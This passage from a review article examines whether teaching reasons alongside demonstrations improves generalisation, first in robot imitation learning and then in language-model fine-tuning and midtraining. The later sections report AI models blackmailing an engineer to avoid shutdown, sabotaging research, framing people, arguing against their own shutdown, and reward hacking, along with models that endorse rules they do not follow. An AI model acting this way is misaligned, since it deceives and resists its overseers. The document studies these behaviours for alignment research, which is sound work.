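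The researchers didn't run plain behavioural cloning on these four tasks, so we can't tell how much an ordinary imitator would have relied on the bowl. They also measured only whether the robot completed the task. They describe robots heading for the wrong place when the distractors moved, but don't report how often the gripper closed beside the bowl.

### Five minutes to teach a robot

The user study does include plain behavioural cloning. Ten students taught the arm to pick up a cup and place it under a coffee machine. Each gave about 9 demonstrations in five minutes with markers and speech, and about 11 in five minutes without them. Dai and colleagues then drew seven minutes of data from each pool, which gave 13 demonstrations for CIVIL and 15 for behavioural cloning.

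CIVIL succeeded in over 77% of tests and behavioural cloning in about 40%. With nine scenes and three training runs, that is roughly 21 successes out of 27 for CIVIL and 11 for behavioural cloning. This is good evidence that a teacher with limited time should spend some of it on markers and speech. The participants found both easy to use, although eight of the ten had interacted with robots before.

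The CIVIL experiment is weaker evidence about coincidences. During teaching, the distracting objects were placed randomly and the cup always started in the same spot. Yet the robots trained without markers or speech failed to pick up the cup in 48% of tests, compared with 15% for CIVIL. The clutter may have distracted these robots, but they may also have been imprecise. Dai and colleagues credit the marker readings for CIVIL's greater precision.

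The study does not test CIVIL with only words or only markers. An earlier method from the same laboratory shows that markers can help without any language. In *RECON*, Ramirez Sanchez, Nemlekar and colleagues taught a robot arm to put toast on a blue plate while a red bowl stood nearby. After four demonstrations, a robot trained without markers associated its movements with both the plate and the bowl, and did badly when the bowl moved. A robot that had also learned to predict the readings from a tracking beacon near the plate delivered the toast accurately. With six demonstrations, the robot trained without markers did almost as well, because the demonstrations covered several arrangements of plate and bowl and so gave some evidence that the bowl was irrelevant.

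Using beacons also took less time than recording another demonstration. Four demonstrations took about 75 seconds with beacons and 66 without, while each additional demonstration took nearly 17. Given this result, markers could account for much of CIVIL's success on the real arm.

### From a task description to a mask

*Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) had already used language to filter what an imitator sees, without markers. The method starts with a list of the objects in view. GPT-4 reads the user's request and selects the object types and colours relevant to it. A program then draws a new image in which the pixels of relevant objects are 1 and all others are 0. The policy learns to imitate from these images and never sees the request. For "bring me the coffee cup", the cup would appear as a white shape and the bowl would disappear.

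A request describes the task without explaining what the expert did. GPT-4 selects what is relevant from general knowledge, without seeing the demonstrations, which works if the expert's reasons are the usual ones. But suppose the expert always takes the cup beside the bowl because the clean cups are there. The request "Bring me a cup" would then produce a mask that shows every cup and hides the bowl, the one thing that distinguishes the right cup. The explanation "This one, because the cups by the bowl are clean" would indicate that the bowl should stay visible. Peng and colleagues partly address this with a version in which a person can correct GPT-4's selection.

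The tests used a simulated world with 29 kinds of object and 81 colours and textures. In one experiment, the robot learned from 50 demonstrations in which the targets had only some colours, such as red and blue. The test scenes had targets in new colours, such as pink, or an extra distracting object. Robots trained on the masks coped better than ordinary imitators, even though the ordinary imitators were trained with added noise to make them more robust.

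Part of this follows from the design, because a policy given only a black-and-white mask can't rely on colour. A harder test would put the two features in conflict, for example with a pink heart beside a red letter. In another variation, the policy received GPT-4's selection as text instead of a mask, and did worse. So the policy benefited from information about where the relevant object was, in addition to what it was.

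In the other experiment, on ambiguous scenes, each training scene held only one candidate object, such as a tomato or an apple, so the robot could ignore the request and pick up whatever was there. The test scenes held both, and the requests included an unfamiliar one, "Bring me a fruit." The robots with masks again did better. This setup nearly isolates whether a robot uses its instructions, but the policy itself may have learned nothing about them. It can still reach for whatever it sees, because GPT-4 has removed everything else.

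The robot therefore needs the language model and the object finder for as long as it is in use. A real four-legged robot with an arm learned two fetching tasks from one demonstration each. Its failures came mostly from the software that names objects, which detected objects but couldn't describe them well.

### Preferences with reasons

*CIVIL* and the masks use language that mostly names objects. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses reasons, but its method, ReCouPLe, isn't imitation learning. ReCouPLe learns a reward function, which scores attempts at a task, from pairs of recorded attempts. Each pair has a label for the better attempt and a reason such as "because the cube is larger". The researchers then train a robot by reinforcement learning to earn a high score. Because the study also includes the same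 comparisons without reasons, its results can show whether a stated reason changes which of two coinciding features a network uses, though not what an imitator would do.

A network represents each attempt τ as a list of numbers, φ. A pretrained language model turns the task description into another list, θ, and the reason into a third, ψ. The reward is the product φᵀθ. ReCouPLe splits φ into a part that lies along the reason and a remainder:

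φ∥ = (φᵀψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ  and  φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

The reward then also has two parts, r∥ and r⊥. Training makes r∥ alone predict which attempt the person preferred. The stricter of two versions also penalises any difference in r⊥ between the two attempts by adding (r⊥(A) − r⊥(B))² to the loss. The looser version only encourages r∥ to account for more of the difference in reward than r⊥ does.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first entry in φ lies along the reason and captures size, the second captures redness, and θ is (1, 1). An attempt with a large red cube has φ = (2, 3) and a reward of 5, while one with a small blue cube has φ = (1, 0) and a reward of 1. If the cubes swap colours, the attempt with the large cube has φ = (2, 0) and a reward of 2, while the one with the small cube has φ = (1, 3) and a higher reward of 4. The stricter version penalises the difference of 3 in redness. Once training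 has removed that difference, the rewards are 2 for the large cube and 1 for the small one, whichever colour each is.

However, these formulas don't force the network to represent size in the direction of the reason "the cube is larger". The language model has only read text, so if the larger cube were always red, the network could put redness in that direction and still satisfy the loss. The mixture of training tasks works against this. The larger cube was always red when the robot picked up or pulled a cube, and always blue when it pushed or placed one, so only size fitted the same reason in every task. Here too, the feature named in the explanation had to vary separately from the misleading one.

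The table shows how often the reward function, when trained on camera images, preferred the right attempt after the colours were swapped. The averages come from the four published figures in each row.

| Training | Pick | Push | Place | Pull | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task, no reasons | 16.7% | 61.0% | 46.0% | 5.3% | 32.3% |
| Four tasks, no reasons | 53.3% | 86.7% | 83.3% | 58.7% | 70.5% |
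| Four tasks, reasons as an additional loss | 80.7% | 96.7% | 94.7% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Four tasks, reasons with projection (stricter version) | 96.0% | 100% | 100% | 98.0% | 98.5% |

The network trained only on pulling scored 5.3%, far below the roughly 50% that guessing would produce, so it had learned to choose almost entirely by colour.

Adding tasks in which the colours were reversed raised the average by 38 points without any reasons, and reasons with projection added another 28. Hwang and colleagues don't report results for a network given reasons but only one task, the closest match to a cup that always stands beside a bowl. Their results show that reasons help a learner use counterexamples from other tasks, but not that reasons can replace those counterexamples.

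The benefit was less consistent when the network received the cubes' sizes, colours and positions as numbers. With two training tasks, the stricter version raised accuracy on swapped picking from 60.0% to 82.0%, while the looser version reached only 63.3%. With four tasks, the stricter version scored 86.0% on pulling, slightly worse than the 90.7% scored by the network without reasons.

Hwang and colleagues found that giving a reason for only a quarter of the comparisons still produced 78.3% accuracy on swapped picking. Using sixteen different wordings worked slightly better than repeating a single sentence (86.7% accuracy), even though some of the wordings mentioned colour, as in "red cube is larger". However, a program chose every reason, and in the cube tasks the reason was always correct.

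### Writing before moving

Robots that run on vision-language-action models can also produce language. In *InSpire* (2025), before each action, a model answers the question "In which direction is the [object] relative to the robot?" with a single word, such as "left" or "grasped". Training penalises wrong answers as well as wrong actions. A program works out the correct answers from the recorded positions, so nobody has to write them.

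This raised a small model's success rate on 90 simulated tasks from 83.3% to 89.5%. On tasks absent from training, success rose from 3.6% to 13.6%, a large relative gain but still a poor result. A larger model on a real arm improved by 25 percentage points on familiar tasks and 26 on new ones. The type of question also mattered. In a separate comparison, asking for the direction raised success on new simulated tasks to 18.0%, while asking for the exact distance raised it only to 6.0%.

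The researchers attribute these gains to the model relying less on spurious correlations, and they show examples where the original model heads for a familiar drawer regardless of its instructions. They did not deliberately put a coincidence in the training data and then remove it at test time, so the gains could also come from generally better spatial skills. In the coffee case, the right answer wouldn't separate the two rules either, because if the cup is always beside the bowl, a model can work out the cup's direction by looking at the bowl. Its pretraining may have taught it to recognise cups, but the written answers alone don't make it use that knowledge.

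### When the filter hides the wrong thing

Someone teaching the coffee task might say "pick up the cup" and forget to mention the coffee machine. Unless the machine has a marker, CIVIL blacks it out, and the policy trains on images that don't show where the cup should go. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that people may leave out an essential object or name an irrelevant one, but they didn't measure the effect.

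Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues measured the effect of misplaced beacons in a simulation where a robot had to move away from a red object while several objects circled around it. A beacon on a neighbouring object was less useful than one on the red object but better than none. Very noisy readings were worse than no beacon, and so was a beacon on a randomly chosen object in each demonstration. The beacon on the neighbouring object presumably helped because that object's position still indicated where the red object was during the test. A beacon on the bowl would be useful for the same reason while the bowl stayed beside the cup, but would mislead the robot once someone moved the bowl.

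Even when the teacher mentions the right object, software may pick out the wrong one. In the user study, Dai and colleagues matched each spoken phrase to a fixed list of the objects in the room, so "black Keurig" led to the coffee maker. An ordinary kitchen has no such list and may contain several cups that fit the same phrase. Such a mistake affects CIVIL only during training, when someone can still check the bounding boxes. The method of Peng and colleagues needs a mask at every moment, so the same mistake can make the robot fail at a task that its policy has learned correctly.

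A mask also can't represent some reasons. The reason "because it is the only square" depends on the other objects, and a mask that shows just the square removes the evidence that it is the only one. Peng and colleagues name relative position as another feature that their method may not capture.

A correct mask can still remove something the robot needs. The bowl is irrelevant to which object the robot should pick up, but it is in front of the cup, and a policy trained without seeing it can't learn to steer around it. In one of Peng and colleagues' tasks, the user avoids this problem by naming the obstacle: "sweep the block without touching the pan". A teacher would therefore have to mention both the object to pick up and everything that affects how the arm should move. Peng and colleagues also gave the policy both the mask and the full image, and it still coped with changed scenes better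 than ordinary imitation. But with the full image, the policy can once again use the bowl to find the cup.

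## Do language models generalise better from demonstrations that include reasons?

A language model acts by writing, so developers can teach it reasons by including them in the example responses, without markers, masks or an extra output head. In May 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published experiments in which this worked far better than examples of good conduct alone. But the examples with reasons also differed in other ways, and later studies have only partly isolated the effect of the reasons.

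### Copying the reason with the answer

Supervised fine-tuning of a language model on example responses is behavioural cloning, as Zhang, Gai and colleagues explain in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (2026). The prompt is the observation, and the response is the expert's action. A response y is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts each one from the prompt x and the tokens before it:

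L = −log π(y | x) = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on training language models, says that the model copies the expert's path but "does not learn why that path was good".

Writing the reason into the response changes what there is to copy. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025), the training target is a reason r followed by an answer y. The logarithm of their joint probability splits into two parts:

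log π(r, y | x) = log π(r | x) + log π(y | x, r)

Raising log π(r | x) teaches the model to produce the reason from the prompt, and raising log π(y | x, r) teaches it to answer once it has written the reason. The length of the reason determines its weight in the loss, so there is no λ to set. If 270 of a response's 300 tokens give reasons and 30 state the decision, nine-tenths of the predictions in the loss are of reason tokens.

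Unlike the agents with separate heads, this model trains on actions that come after a written reason. It can still ignore the reason if the prompt alone predicts the action.

### Ten thousand examples of good conduct

Anthropic found in earlier research that AI models sometimes took drastic action in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used three such scenarios, which gave the model an incentive to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The misalignment rate is how often the model did so, averaged over the three scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4's initial rate was 22%. Anthropic had pretrained it before publishing the scenarios, so its pretraining data couldn't have included discussion of them.

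The researchers first trained on close copies of the test. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, and a judging model discarded the responses in which the AI gave in. Training on the remaining transcripts, about 10,000 of them or 30 million tokens, lowered the rate only to 15%.

Kutasov and colleagues then changed how Claude wrote the responses by adding an instruction to the system prompt, the text that precedes a conversation. They removed the instruction before training. The most effective instruction asked Claude to think carefully about the role of AI agents, be open about uncertainty, respect established rules and defer to humans on final decisions. The new responses were more likely to discuss ethics and values instead of just passing up the chance to misbehave. Training on them lowered the rate to about 3%,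 and a larger set of about 85 million tokens lowered it to about 1%. The results were similar when the researchers repeated some of the measurements with exactly 8,000 transcripts in every set, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference.

These reasons appear in the visible text of the answer. Claude models can also reason in a separate passage before answering, which Anthropic calls extended thinking, but the researchers turned this off for all these datasets.

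### Advice on someone else's dilemma

Training a model on near-copies of a test may teach it little beyond the test. Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. In one example, the person in charge of a power grid's cybersecurity asks how much automated defences should be allowed to do without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold, explains what the decision depends on, and suggests ways to make human approval faster.

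Training on 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as training on the 85 million tokens of near-copies, even though the test requires the model to use tools and act on its own. Published samples from the blackmail scenario suggest that the training improved the model's reasons. Models that choose blackmail by default often give reasons too, but bad ones, such as that a shutdown would end their ability to serve their assigned goal. The model trained on advice considered five options, rejected blackmail as manipulative, and accepted the shutdown as a legitimate company decision.

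To produce the advice, Claude first drafted a scenario from one part of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a document describing how the model should think, behave and weigh its goals. It then improved the scenario and answered it under an instruction to follow the constitution. Finally, a fresh copy of Claude was shown the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer. When the scenarios were not improved, the misalignment rate was 2%, within the margin of error of the full method. Without the final rewrite, the rate was 19%, hardly better than the original 22%.

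### Beyond the three scenarios

On an older version of Anthropic's automated assessment, which looks for many kinds of misbehaviour, the model trained on 3 million tokens of advice scored best overall, ahead of models trained on 30 million and 85 million tokens of near-copies. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on near-copies can make misalignment harder to detect, because it lowers the score on the test they resemble without much reducing misalignment elsewhere.

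Two of Anthropic's released models show a similar contrast. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which trained on the near-copies, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not train on the near-copies. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

The wider assessment is good evidence that the advice taught the model something more general than how to pass the test, but not that the reasons were responsible. The 85-million-token set also consisted of responses written to include careful ethical reasoning, and it did as well as the advice on the three scenarios but worse on the wider assessment. The most obvious difference between the two sets was the situation in which the reasoning appeared.

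### A constitution and some stories

Kutasov and colleagues also tried midtraining. They trained a base model on documents about the constitution, mixed with fictional stories about AIs that behave well, and then fine-tuned it on ordinary conversations. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail or similar temptations. Both figures are for the blackmail scenario alone, so they aren't comparable with the 22% average.

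In the stories, a narrator can describe how a character reaches a decision as well as what the character does. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Many were about ordinary difficult conversations and showed an AI setting boundaries or handling self-criticism. The researchers don't know whether this emphasis on psychological health matters, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have the same effect.

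They argue that Claude 4's safety training left a gap because it consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat. In situations that safety training doesn't cover, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, so it may treat a test as the opening of a dramatic story and continue it as science fiction often does. They support this with the finding that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a research sabotage scenario when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. On this account, the documents change what the model falls back on, and a detailed picture of Claude's character lets later training on a few traits bring out the rest.

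After this training, models didn't fully adopt the picture of Claude as their own. They still gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, as did Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers also found that models with better recall of the constitution blackmailed less, and took this as a sign that the models had absorbed its values to some extent. But those models had trained on very different amounts of text, and training on more text could have separately improved recall and reduced blackmail.

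The fall from 65% to 19% is relative to a baseline with no documents. The result therefore supports training on such documents, which improved behaviour even after further reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show how much the reasons in them contributed.

### What else changed with the reasons

The experiments in *Teaching Claude Why* support only the claim that carefully written responses work better than plain ones. This is weaker than the claim in one of the paper's headings, that "the reasons matter more than the actions".

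The plain responses also included reasons. In a published sample, an AI that inspects damaged boats considers sabotaging a rival system and declines because doing so "would compromise my integrity". The 15% and 3% results therefore compare responses that contain less reasoning about ethics with responses that contain more.

The actions also differed. The judging model checked only that the AI had not given in. In the sample written under the most effective instruction, the AI also plans to finish its urgent work, record the situation openly, object to an unfair performance measure and raise the matter through proper channels. A model could learn to misbehave less by copying this conduct, regardless of the reasons given for it.

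The 19% result fits least well with the idea that reasons alone are enough. Claude had already been instructed to follow the constitution when it wrote those answers, and they probably included reasons, since it is hard to advise someone on a dilemma without giving any. The final rewriting may have improved the reasons, but it may also have improved the advice or made the style more consistent.

Changes to training that don't alter the reasons can also help. Kutasov and colleagues report that placing an instruction to "stop at nothing" before well-behaved responses during training lowered the misalignment rate further. In separate reinforcement learning experiments, performance on the three scenarios improved faster when they added both descriptions of tools the model didn't need and more varied system prompts.

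The researchers also didn't control any single spurious feature. An AI that declines to alter a rival's test results may have learned not to deceive people, not to break company rules, or not to do things that look like a test. All three rules fit the demonstration, and the test scenarios don't include cases where they would lead to different behaviour.

A better experiment would train two models on the same responses and change only the reasons. Suppose an AI declines to alter test results. In one version, it explains that the change would deceive people who rely on the results. In the other, it explains that the change would show up in the audit log. The actions, length, writer and number of revisions would stay the same. Researchers would then tempt both models in the same way, with the audit log switched off. They should score what each model does, not how ethical it sounds. If the models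 acted differently, only the reasons could account for it, much as in the odd-one-out game.

### Studies that changed the reasons

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run this whole experiment on example responses. Baines and colleagues came close in their work on the charter and profit motives, but they put the motives into documents. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) ran several parts of the experiment on small models, with three training runs per condition.

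Their animal welfare experiment comes closest to testing this question. GPT-4.1 answered everyday questions, such as whether to kill a harmless spider, and gave reasons based on the animal's possible suffering. It then rewrote each answer with the same recommendation but practical reasons. In both versions it advised moving the spider outside, first because the spider may have experiences that matter, and then because this avoids a mess. Models trained on the welfare reasons showed more concern for animals on 200 new prompts than models trained on the practical ones. The models trained on welfare reasons also answered coding questions normally, without bringing up animals.

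Since the recommendations matched, the reasons must have caused the difference. But a judging model scored how much concern each response showed, and a trained model can raise that score by copying phrases about suffering, even if it recommends moving the spider exactly as often as before. The experiment therefore shows that models learn to give the reasons in their demonstrations, but not whether they act on those reasons in new situations.

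The other trait was self-preservation, in which a model argues against being shut down. In 36 simulated conversations, models trained on the most explicit reasons for staying in operation argued most strongly against shutdown. This fits the earlier conclusion that a bad explanation can steer an agent as effectively as a good one. However, de la Fuente and Conmy acknowledge that their control was weak here, because the rewritten answers still argued for keeping the model running, for example because a shutdown would disrupt users.

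The results also depended on which model wrote the training responses. GPT-4.1 and a larger model from the same family as the trained model each rewrote the same initial answers about animals to make the welfare reasons more explicit. Training on GPT-4.1's versions gave an average concern score of 2.03 out of 5, compared with 1.65 for the larger model's versions. GPT-4.1's versions also reduced the trained model's accuracy on difficult science questions more. So the quality or style of a response can change the result even when the intended reasons are the same.

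In their simplest experiment, they trained a model on 150 maths problems in which the final answer always appeared in a box. These examples fit both "box every final answer" and "box the answers to maths problems", so they tested the model on questions about other subjects, where the two rules differ. In some conditions, each training response began with an added sentence.

| Sentence at the start of each training response | Boxed answers to non-maths questions |
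|---|---|
| None | 10.3% |
| A statement that the model always boxes its final answer | 94.5% |
| "This is one question from a larger set of problems." | 62.5% |
| "I always put my full effort into every question" | 44.5% |
| Other neutral sentences | 21.5–24.7% |

The statement about boxing produced a gain of 84 percentage points, only 32 more than the most effective neutral sentence. Without the neutral sentences for comparison, the whole gain would have seemed to come from the statement's content. De la Fuente and Conmy can't explain why the most effective neutral sentence works so well, although they suspect it encourages the model to treat any prompt as a problem with a formatted answer. Nobody ran an equivalent control for the responses in *Teaching Claude Why*, so some of the fall from 15% to 3% could also have an unexpected cause.

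The statement about boxing gives a rule without a reason, and the model probably follows the rule because it has just written it down. When the researchers removed the training signal from the boxed answers themselves, the model still boxed 97.4% of its answers to non-maths questions. The model only had to learn to write the statement, because it could already follow such an instruction.

In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) put the reason after the answer, as Ross and colleagues did. They trained a 400-million-parameter model to judge whether a prompt was safe. With LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, learning to write a one-sentence reason after the verdict raised accuracy by 4.0 points. An empty sentence of the same length added nothing, so the benefit did not come from more text to predict. Neutral sentences may have helped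 in the boxing experiment because they came before the answer and could influence it.

Alderete and colleagues also review a 2024 study by Wadhwa and colleagues that examined what makes a reason helpful. Reasons with their words shuffled kept most of the benefit, and a few words linking the input to the answer worked as well as the full text. In those tasks, pointing to the relevant features seems to have mattered more than the argument connecting them.

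The 4.0 points came from prompts similar to those in training. On prompts that looked harmful but weren't, every model that Alderete and colleagues trained, with or without reasons, wrongly flagged between 27% and 66% as unsafe. A larger model given only instructions and no training on the task flagged 2–3%. The trained models had apparently learned to react to alarming wording, even when they had also learned to write reasons.

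## Can documents about motives settle what demonstrations leave open?

Reasons can also come from midtraining documents, while the demonstrations show only actions. Baines and colleagues tested this with the shipping decisions mentioned earlier, the closest language-model counterpart of the confounded odd-one-out scenes. In their invented world of sea trade, an AI clerk assigns crews to trading runs. The clerk may be applying a charter that shares out the work fairly, or choosing the cheapest crew to maximise profit.

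### One decision, two motives

Under the charter, a crew qualifies for a run only if its skill rating is at least as high as the run's difficulty, it has completed fewer than three runs that week, and it has any specialty the run requires. Among qualifying crews, the run goes to the one with the fewest runs that year, regardless of price. To break a tie, the clerk compares how long each crew has waited since its last run, then its deferrals that quarter, and finally its registry rank.

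In one published demonstration, a run of difficulty 4 needs three sailors for five days. Five crews with the right specialty have bid, each quoting a mobilisation fee, a daily rate per sailor and a supplement for the specialty. Kest asks for 40 coins to mobilise, 20 per sailor per day and a supplement of 65, for a total of 40 + (20 × 3 × 5) + 65 = 405 coins. The table gives the totals for all five crews, along with an invented variation in which Uvara's mobilisation fee is 35 coins instead of 235.

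| Crew | Skill | Total price | Total price in the variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kest | 5 | 405 | 405 |
| Uvara | 2 | 510 | 310 |
| Ilyan | 3 | 795 | 795 |
| Jorra | 2 | 815 | 815 |
| Aldren | 3 | 890 | 890 |

Only Kest has the skill for this run, so the charter requires the clerk to choose Kest. Kest is also the cheapest, so a clerk that cares only about profit makes the same choice. The demonstrated response is a single line that assigns the run to Kest and gives no reason.

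In the variation, the charter still requires Kest, but Uvara is now 95 coins cheaper. Baines and colleagues built their test cases the same way, adjusting prices until the two motives led to different crews. On average, the charter's choice cost about one and a half times as much as the cheapest crew.

### What the documents added

Language models wrote the midtraining documents as memos, incident reports, newspaper articles and other everyday texts. One set describes AI clerks whose purpose is to apply the charter exactly, and the other describes clerks whose purpose is to keep as many coins as possible for the operator. Neither set was designed to mention the rival motive and reject it. A control model was trained on unrelated text instead.

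The largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, has about 110 billion parameters. It was trained on 190 million tokens about its motive, then on following ordinary instructions, and finally on 8,192 dispatch demonstrations. The table shows the percentage of its answers that followed the charter and the percentage that maximised profit when the motives conflicted. The remaining answers named another crew or were unreadable.

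| Documents | All demonstrations ambiguous | 164 replaced to favour profit | 164 replaced to favour the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the charter | 90 charter, 7 profit | 13 charter, 82 profit | 92 charter, 5 profit |
| Unrelated | 37 charter, 55 profit | 5 charter, 92 profit | 77 charter, 9 profit |
| About profit | 5 charter, 92 profit | 0 charter, 62 profit | 38 charter, 46 profit |

The documents clearly worked when the demonstrations were ambiguous. Compared with the control, they raised charter choices by 53 percentage points and profit choices by 37. The control model shows what a model does by default, a comparison the 2023 imitation experiment lacked.

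The effect depended on model size. Gemma 3 4B chose by profit about 80% of the time, regardless of the documents it was given. Charter documents raised the share of choices that followed the charter from 22% to 65% in the 12B model and from 43% to 75% in the 27B model.

Auxiliary prediction could favour shape over colour only if the two varied separately somewhere in the training data. Documents can provide that kind of variation for the two motives, which the demonstrations never separate. One sample memo lists four crews' runs, waiting times and deferrals, and identifies the crew that should get the run. It gives no prices, so a model can't predict the right crew by picking the cheapest.

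### 164 contrary examples

Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the 8,192 demonstrations, or 2%, with cases where the motives conflicted and the response followed the motive the documents had not described. Charter choices fell from 90% to 13% in the model trained on charter documents, and profit choices fell from 92% to 46% in the model trained on profit documents.

Baines and colleagues describe this as a reversal in both directions, but the model trained on profit documents still chose profit slightly more often than the charter. After the same 164 examples in favour of the charter, the control model chose profit only 9% of the time, so the profit documents made a difference of 37 percentage points, the same as before. By contrast, the effect of the charter documents shrank from 53 points to 8.

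With the 164 examples in favour of profit, the data are no longer confounded, because the profit motive fits every demonstration and the charter fits only 98% of them. A learner that relies on its demonstrations should therefore switch from the charter to the profit motive. Fine-tuning has worked as intended if those examples show what the developer wants, but if they are mistakes, wrong labels on 2% of the demonstrations have undone the effect of midtraining.

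In a further experiment, Baines and colleagues made 80% of the demonstrations ambiguous, 10% favourable to the charter and 10% favourable to profit. This mixture removed most of the documents' benefit. The result is harder to explain away because neither motive fitted all the demonstrations, so the documents could have decided between them.

Training on more documents about the charter barely helped. After the 164 contrary examples, a model trained on a billion tokens of them followed the charter in 17% of cases, compared with 13% for a model trained on about a fifth as many. Baines and colleagues describe a similar result in *Constitutional Midtraining* (Cho and colleagues, 2026), where documents about a constitution helped in several settings, but less when the model had to resist active pressure.

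The contrary examples also made the model more sensitive to price. After purely ambiguous demonstrations, the model trained on charter documents chose the charter's crew about as often when that crew was expensive as when it was nearly the cheapest. After the contrary examples, it chose that crew much less often as the extra cost rose. It may therefore have kept some preference for the charter, but a modest saving could outweigh it.

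### Endorsing the charter without following it

The model that followed the charter 90% of the time and the one that followed it 13% of the time were almost indistinguishable in conversation. Both did about equally well on a multiple-choice quiz about the charter, and both recited its criteria when asked how they would pick a crew. They also favoured rules over savings at similar rates on questions such as whether to give the next order to the supplier owed it under a fairness policy or to a cheaper one.

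The 164 examples changed how the model assigned crews but not what it said about assigning them, so a developer who only interviewed these models would have missed the difference. Both models answered the same questions, so the wording can't easily explain why their answers didn't reveal the difference.

Google DeepMind researchers found a similar gap in June 2026, when they tried to give Gemini 3 Flash a set of good traits. Their early midtrained models could name more of the traits when asked about important values, but did not reliably show them in conversation. Later versions did better. The researchers also used four tests unlike the training data. Midtraining improved behaviour on most of them and often added to the benefit of demonstrations, but demonstrations improved behaviour on all four.

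Those results came after many weeks of failed attempts, which often caused severe losses of general ability. For each document, the researchers planned which trait it would show, how the trait would appear and why the action reflected it. They list this planning among the changes that seemed to help, but they did not test it separately, so it is unknown how much explaining the "why" contributed.

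*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes a more troubling case involving reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in a test to score well without doing the task. Models that learn to do this can start to misbehave in unrelated situations. A training prompt that calls reward hacking acceptable can prevent this spread, presumably because the model no longer treats its cheating as a sign of bad character. Jose and Stastny put the same message into about 56,000 documents to test whether having a model read them beforehand could replace the prompt.

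The model seemed to accept the message. It spoke favourably of reward hacking, defended it in debate, and approved of examples of its own cheating. Yet once it had learned to cheat, it misbehaved more widely than models that had never read the documents. Its training runs had combined scores of 0.37 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is worse, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

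In another experiment, the documents linked reward hacking to particular ethical opinions, a connection the model had no prior reason to make. After learning to cheat, the model did adopt those opinions. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create new associations but do not easily override old ones. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) also had some success with a new association. Their documents tied unsafe behaviour to an invented label, which limited how far the behaviour spread in a 120-billion-parameter model. The result did not carry over reliably to a smaller and a larger model from the same family.

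On this account, the dispatch experiments were a favourable test of documents, because the charter, ports and crews were all fictional and the model had few earlier associations with them. By contrast, models learn many associations with motives such as honesty or self-preservation during pretraining.

### Rules that no demonstration showed

Developers can't demonstrate good conduct in every situation, so they hope documents will cover the rest. Baines and colleagues tested this with two of the charter's seven rules for choosing a crew, the weekly limit and the comparison of deferrals. The documents covered all seven rules. The demonstrations always followed the charter, even when doing so was more expensive, but only the other five rules ever affected which crew was chosen.

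Models with and without the charter documents learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly. When the choice depended on one of the two rules that were not demonstrated, GLM-4.5-Air made the charter's choice 53% of the time with the documents and 19% without them. Gemma 3 27B did so 37% of the time with the documents and 26% without them. The documents helped, but both models still often chose wrongly on rules they had read about at length.

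Even this benefit came partly from demonstrations inside the documents. About half of the charter documents worked through a particular case, as the memo about four crews does, and the rest discussed the practice and its purpose in general terms. The gain from midtraining shrank when the researchers replaced the worked cases for the two undemonstrated rules with general discussion. They report that it fell "by a factor of 0.73" in GLM-4.5-Air and 0.35 in Gemma, but don't define the factor. GLM kept about 9 of its 34 percentage points if the gain fell *by* 73%, or about 25 if it fell *to* 73%.

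In a separate experiment on Gemma 3 12B, the researchers removed the worked cases for every rule from the documents, then trained the model on ambiguous demonstrations. Charter choices rose from 22% in the control to only 37%, compared with 65% when the documents included worked cases. Removing the cases made almost no difference to the effect of the documents about profit, perhaps because "choose the lowest total" is much easier to apply from a description than a list of tests and tie-breaks.

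These results bear on whether a model benefits from the stated motive or from seeing it applied. For the charter, about two-thirds of the benefit disappeared when the worked cases were removed. General discussion still had some effect, though it wasn't entirely free of examples. One of the general documents mentions a crew with three deferrals and another with one, and says which crew takes precedence.

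Baines and colleagues also invented Python 4, a fictional version of Python, to test rules unrelated to motives. For example, every line ends in two semicolons, and logical expressions use "AND" instead of "and". The documents described eight such rules, and the demonstration programs followed four of them.

Fine-tuning made models less likely to use the four undemonstrated rules. With 1,024 training examples, about a tenth of them ordinary conversation, GLM-4.5-Air's use of these rules fell from 74.6% to 49.6%, and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4's fell from 47.7% to 9.2%. This surprised the researchers. The models may have learned to leave the four rules out because the researchers had chosen training programs in which none of them appeared.

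The models still solved more programming problems as training went on, including problems whose reference solutions used the undemonstrated rules. They mostly avoided those rules, for instance by multiplying two tables of numbers the long way instead of using Python 4's built-in operator. Counting correct programs would have wrongly suggested that the models had adopted all eight rules.

### After reinforcement learning

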